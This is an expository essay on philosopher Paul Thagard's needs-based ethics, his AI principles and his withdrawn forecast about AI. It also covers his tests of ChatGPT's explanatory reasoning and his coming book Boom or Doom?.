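Thagard bases his ethics on vital needs, the things a being must have to live and do well. A person may want a sports car but needs water. In *Notes for Chapter 1*, Thagard (2025) cites the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci on human needs. According to their self-determination theory, people have three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and close relations with others. This approach is attractive partly because biologists and psychologists can investigate what a being needs, so part of a moral dispute becomes a dispute about evidence. Thagard must still assume that meeting such needs is good, which evidence alone cannot establish.

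An ethics based on needs would cover too much without some limit on whose needs count. Bacteria need nutrients, but disinfecting a kitchen wrongs nobody. Consciousness is a natural limit, because a being that feels nothing cannot suffer when its needs go unmet. If Reber were right that bacteria are conscious, moral objections to disinfecting a kitchen would be harder to dismiss.

On Thagard's view, animals deserve moral concern, but not equally with people. He holds that mammals can suffer, so a farmer who keeps a pig in a crate too small to turn around in harms it, however intelligent it is. Fish have a similar claim if they feel pain. People have needs that pigs lack, such as directing their own lives by long-term plans, which gives Thagard a reason to deny that the two are moral equals. If he is right about recursion, pigs also cannot follow the Golden Rule, so people have duties to pigs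 that pigs do not have to them. Basing moral treatment on needs rather than intelligence also protects human infants, who would score below an adult chimpanzee on much of the checklist.

A computer needs electricity, but Thagard distinguishes this from an animal's need for energy. An animal that gets too little energy starves, while a computer that uses too much is discarded by its users, whose needs are the ones at stake. He doubts that computers will ever deserve the same moral status as people, because emotion and conscious experience are so important to human ethical life. But if a machine could suffer, an ethics based on needs would have to take its suffering into account.

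### Principles for AI

In chapter 8, Thagard applies the same ethics to policy, recommending ways to ensure that progress in AI helps satisfy human needs. He organises existing proposals around four values familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. He begins with the Asilomar principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

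Thagard (2020), in *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8*, sorts another 68 principles from eight sources, including the European Commission, Google, IBM and Microsoft. He counts 42 that concern avoiding harm, 36 doing good (the entries in his table add up to 35), 15 justice and 14 autonomy, with some principles counted under more than one value. About four-fifths of the principles therefore do not address autonomy, which matters more if Ryan and Deci are right that autonomy is a basic psychological need.

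The counts depend on how Thagard reads each principle. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* reproduces one that forbids designing robots to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. Thagard lists it only under avoiding harm, but it also protects autonomy, because a lonely man who believes that his companion robot loves him may give up friends or money for it.

Sorting the principles does not settle what to do when the values conflict. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and she refuses. Telling her doctor might protect her health but would override her decision. One can at least approach the case through Thagard's ethics by asking how badly she needs the medicine and how badly she needs control over her own treatment.

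## The reviews, and Thagard's withdrawal of his forecast about AI

*Bots and Beasts* received only three reviews, one on the technology news site Ars Technica and two in philosophy journals. According to the headline of Diana Gitig's Ars Technica review, the attempt to compare different kinds of intelligence "falls a bit short". That is a fair criticism of the ratings, which rest on one man's judgement, but it is too harsh on the checklist, because anyone who goes through its twenty items has to specify in what way a chess program or a dolphin is smart.

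Brendan Shea, a philosopher at Rochester Community and Technical College, reviewed Thagard's book for *Teaching Philosophy* in 2022. He praises its clear and succinct explanations and recommends it to people who teach philosophy of mind or philosophy of technology. This is good advice because two students who fill in report cards for the same octopus will probably disagree about some items, and they will have to decide what counts as evidence of planning or emotion to settle the matter.

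The reviewer for *Essays in Philosophy* finds the book enjoyable and thought-provoking, suspects that intelligence has many dimensions, and credits Thagard with illuminating a lot of them. This many-dimensional view supports Thagard's use of a list, but it also leaves his conclusion that animals fall far short of people open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking minds on a single scale.

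Thagard's publisher quotes both journals to advertise the book, so the quotations lean towards praise. A reviewer who writes that there is "a lot to like" usually has complaints too. The bookseller NHBS prints the quotations beside an endorsement by Erik Mueller, a senior director of machine learning engineering at the bank Capital One, who recommends the book's inventory of features and mechanisms for comparing people, animals and machines. His endorsement carries less weight than a review because endorsements are meant to sell books.

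Shea's review came out in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT. By the time MIT Press issued the paperback in April 2024, the chapter on machines was badly out of date, and Thagard has been as blunt about this as anyone.

### The forecast of centuries

At the end of that chapter (p. 90), Thagard predicted that filling the gaps in AI's performance would probably take centuries rather than decades. In the January 2026 draft of his next book, he withdraws the forecast: "I have never been so wrong so fast." He says that ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions astonished him, although some were wrong, and that GPT-4 was dramatically better a few months later. ChatGPT was also the first program he had seen that convincingly passed the Turing test, in which people guess whether they are talking to a person or a computer.

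The forecast failed partly because AI improved in a way Thagard had not planned for. In the preface to *Bots and Beasts*, he offered his assessment of AI's limitations as a blueprint for research towards human-level intelligence. Following this blueprint would naturally mean building in the mechanisms that AI lacked, such as analogies or emotions. OpenAI instead used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017.

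A transformer first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then adds numbers that mark the word's position, so that "the cat chases the chipmunk" stays distinct from "the chipmunk chases the cat". A step called attention calculates how much each word should affect the interpretation of the others. During training, the network makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce the error. Whatever the network can do with cats or analogies, it learns from the data, without anyone writing in rules or procedures for them.

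OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, so the technique was already three years old when *Bots and Beasts* came out. Thagard had not foreseen how much it would gain from larger networks and more text. He now attributes its success partly to transformers running efficiently even with billions of connections, and to training on the web, which lets them produce text on almost any topic. The narrowness of programs such as AlphaZero and Watson had been a large part of the case against the machines of 2021, and it was one of the first limitations that newer models overcame.

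Thagard now thinks that ChatGPT writes better poems and short stories than most people, so much of the gap he saw in AI's creativity closed within a few years. Taken literally, the forecast might not need withdrawing yet, because he thinks that AI still lacks consciousness and emotion, and filling all the gaps could still take centuries. But that would be a poor defence of the forecast, because he had given leading AI models low ratings on all eight mechanisms, including language and concepts.

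### What Thagard now grants AI

In the draft, Thagard credits AI models with knowledge, explanation, understanding and causal reasoning. Much of his argument is a reply to critics who think the models' fluent text only looks like the product of thought.

Thagard replaces philosophers' traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief with the kind of analysis he uses for intelligence. On his account, the typical features of knowledge include representations that roughly match the world and a reliable way of acquiring them. He argues that ChatGPT's vectors and trained connections represent things much as patterns of firing in a brain do, even though no single connection represents anything. If ChatGPT knows biology, that explains why it can answer countless questions about it.

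Reliability is the weak point in this case. Thagard considers an error rate of 3% pretty good and one of 20% too high for knowledge. He cites an OpenAI estimate that 5% to 20% of ChatGPT's answers are wrong, and more favourable estimates of around 3%. By his own standard, whether ChatGPT has knowledge depends on which estimate is right. He concludes that it is "at least somewhat capable of knowledge", and he expects the error rate to fall. He has seen some improvement himself. When he asked GPT-4 how having a pet had affected his philosophy, its answer included a made-up dog. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 model replied that there was no published record of his owning a pet, and then suggested how one might have influenced him.

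Thagard separates the ability to understand from the feeling of understanding, which he says is often bogus. Someone can feel sure that they understand a tax form and still fill it in wrongly. He judges understanding by whether someone can connect a thing with what they already know, apply it in new situations, generalise about it and explain it to others. ChatGPT can do all of this, so he sees no need for it to feel anything in order to understand.

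He has more trouble with meaning. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who exchanges Chinese symbols by following rules, without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that computers likewise handle symbols that mean nothing to them. Thagard replies that ChatGPT's words connect to the world through the people who wrote its training texts. He has never been to India, but he understands the Taj Mahal fairly well from reading about it. The comparison is limited, because he has walked around other buildings and knows what stone feels like, while ChatGPT learned about buildings and stone only from text. Thagard partly concedes this, regarding the lack of direct contact with the world as one of ChatGPT's major limitations, but he expects robots with cameras and touch sensors to remove it.

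Thagard still holds that current AI models have no emotions or consciousness, and he finds "not even a hint of free will" in the silicon chips that run them. He also says that they lack the biological sense of time that lets animals keep track of before and after without a clock, and that ChatGPT cannot milk a cow, though it can explain how. He leaves open whether AI could become conscious, as he did in his earlier argument about energy. Because he ties moral status to emotion and conscious experience, his new view of machine intelligence gives him no reason to change his view of how people should treat machines.

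### The tests of explanatory inference

Some of this rests on tests Thagard ran himself. In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) proposed benchmarks for explanatory inference, which philosophers also call abduction: the creation and evaluation of hypotheses that explain something. A mechanic who hears a rattle creates a hypothesis when she thinks of a loose exhaust pipe, and evaluates it when she decides that a loose pipe explains the rattle better than a worn bearing would.

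Thagard found that ChatGPT could create and evaluate explanations in many domains, though only with words and pictures. It made him a picture of a bicycle crashing into a Tesla, for example, as one explanation of how a car might get scratched. It could not taste a soup to work out what went wrong, as a cook can. To test evaluation, he gave it competing theories in more than twenty domains, and he reports that it was excellent at picking the best. For instance, it preferred human energy consumption to random fluctuation as an explanation of global warming. Thagard tested the ChatGPT of 2024, and later models reason considerably better.

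Thagard also used two examples from well-known critics. Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that machine learning can describe and predict but cannot explain. They wrote that explaining why a dropped apple falls requires knowing that it would not have fallen without gravity. Thagard asked GPT-4 what happens when someone holding an apple opens their hand, what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, and what would have happened without gravity. It answered all three questions correctly, and Thagard's son, an engineer, gave comparable answers.

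The other example came from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. In her experiments, children work out which objects are "blickets" by noticing which ones set off a machine, and they ignore shape and colour when those make no difference. Gopnik and her colleagues reported that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, failed this task, and they argued that such models imitate but do not innovate. Thagard changed "blicket" to "gooble" so that ChatGPT could not look up the answer. ChatGPT identified the right object immediately, and Google's newer Gemini model also succeeded. He concludes that Gopnik's team had tested an obsolete model.

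The apple test is a good response to Chomsky. He and his colleagues had made a general claim about what such programs cannot do, and a program did it on their own example. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT reasoned its way to the answers, because it might have recalled something similar from its training. A student who had memorised a textbook could also choose the right explanation of global warming. Replacing one word blocks the simplest kind of recall, but the structure of the blicket experiment stays the same, and published papers describe it in detail. The Attribution Procedure is meant for behaviours with more than one possible explanation, and recall is a serious alternative to reasoning for many of Thagard's questions. New problems with unfamiliar answers would have tested reasoning better.

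Thagard also asked ChatGPT how it had found the gooble. It replied that it had formed hypotheses about what might set off the machine, and that it had not used Bayesian probabilities because it lacked the relevant numbers. Thagard thinks this analysis is too subtle to have come from the people who gave ChatGPT feedback during training. But a model trained on many accounts of causal reasoning can write a plausible one without having reasoned that way, so ChatGPT's correct answer is better evidence than its explanation.

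*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is much more sceptical. It distinguishes weak abduction, which only generates hypotheses, from strong abduction, which infers the best one. It argues that language models can seem to perform strong abduction when a user supplies all the candidate hypotheses, but that they are recognising patterns that match human preferences about explanations and lack explicit reasoning. Thagard's test with competing theories could be explained this way. His tests of creating hypotheses are harder to explain this way, because the model has to supply the candidates.

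Recall is no longer a good general explanation for the performance of late-2026 models. In November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The system had no earlier proof to remember. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The result bears more on problem solving and reasoning in Thagard's checklist than on abduction, because proving a theorem is different from explaining why a car is scratched.

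The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) found no widely adopted framework for defining or measuring abduction in language models. Most existing benchmarks cover narrow domains, stay fixed once published and do too little to separate generating hypotheses from selecting them. Thagard at least avoids the last problem, because he separates creating hypotheses from evaluating them. New benchmarks continue to appear, including *AbductionBench* (2026) in November.

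### Success without coherence

In the tests, ChatGPT also replied that it did not evaluate theories by explanatory coherence, the standard Thagard has defended for decades, or by Bayesian inference. In the draft he nevertheless suspects that training produces something like coherence. If one document in the training data gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, the many that give Ottawa will outweigh it. He suggests that someone try to show that training creates the constraints his theory needs.

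By June 2026 he had put the point more starkly in the abstract of a talk, UQAM's *Coherence versus probability in models of reasoning and decision making* (2026). He writes that powerful new AI models seem to use neither method, and asks what their success implies about rational thinking. The two positions are compatible if "use" means carrying out an explicit calculation, since a network could reach coherent conclusions without adding up constraints. The Toronto example is weak evidence that networks do this, though, because counting how many documents name each city would also produce Ottawa, without any explanatory coherence. A better test would use a case where most documents repeat a mistake and a few contain the evidence against it.

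### *Boom or Doom?* and the checklist

MIT Press is due to publish the finished book, *Boom or Doom?*, on 2 February 2027. Thagard has dropped the old ratings of machines but kept the items. According to the publisher's description, he appraises general intelligence and superintelligence using "a comprehensive theory of the features and mechanisms of intelligence". General intelligence means roughly the human range of abilities in a machine, and superintelligence means abilities well beyond that. In the January draft, the third chapter has a section each on the features and mechanisms of machine intelligence, followed by discussion of these two subjects.

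Keeping the items makes sense, because ChatGPT made only the judgements about particular machines obsolete. The items may be less useful for superintelligence. They describe human abilities, so they can show that a machine has caught up with people more easily than they can show how far ahead it is. They would still capture some differences. Thagard notes that AI models can absorb all of Wikipedia and talk to thousands of people at once, which would count as an extreme degree of learning and communicating.

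In the last chapter, Thagard argues that generative AI is a poor model of human minds and brains, though he also calls it intelligent. So he now separates how intelligent a machine is from how much it works like a person, which the 2021 report cards did not do.

Thagard's ethical views have changed less than his forecast. He still asks how AI affects human needs, and he worries that it will threaten people's sense of competence by taking their jobs, their relationships by offering artificial girlfriends, and their autonomy through disinformation and weapons. He also sees large benefits in medicine and education. *Bots and Beasts* treated human-level AI as a distant prospect, but he now wants governments to regulate AI urgently and writes that he would be "greatly relieved" if its accomplishments turned out to be hype.

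The January draft is itself becoming outdated on at least one item. Thagard wrote that ChatGPT on its own can describe a procedure but "cannot actually do anything". He was thinking of milking cows and clearing drains, which still require a body, but AI agents now do much work on computers. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The projects require planning and acting as well as problem solving, and the professionals still do better on more than half of them.
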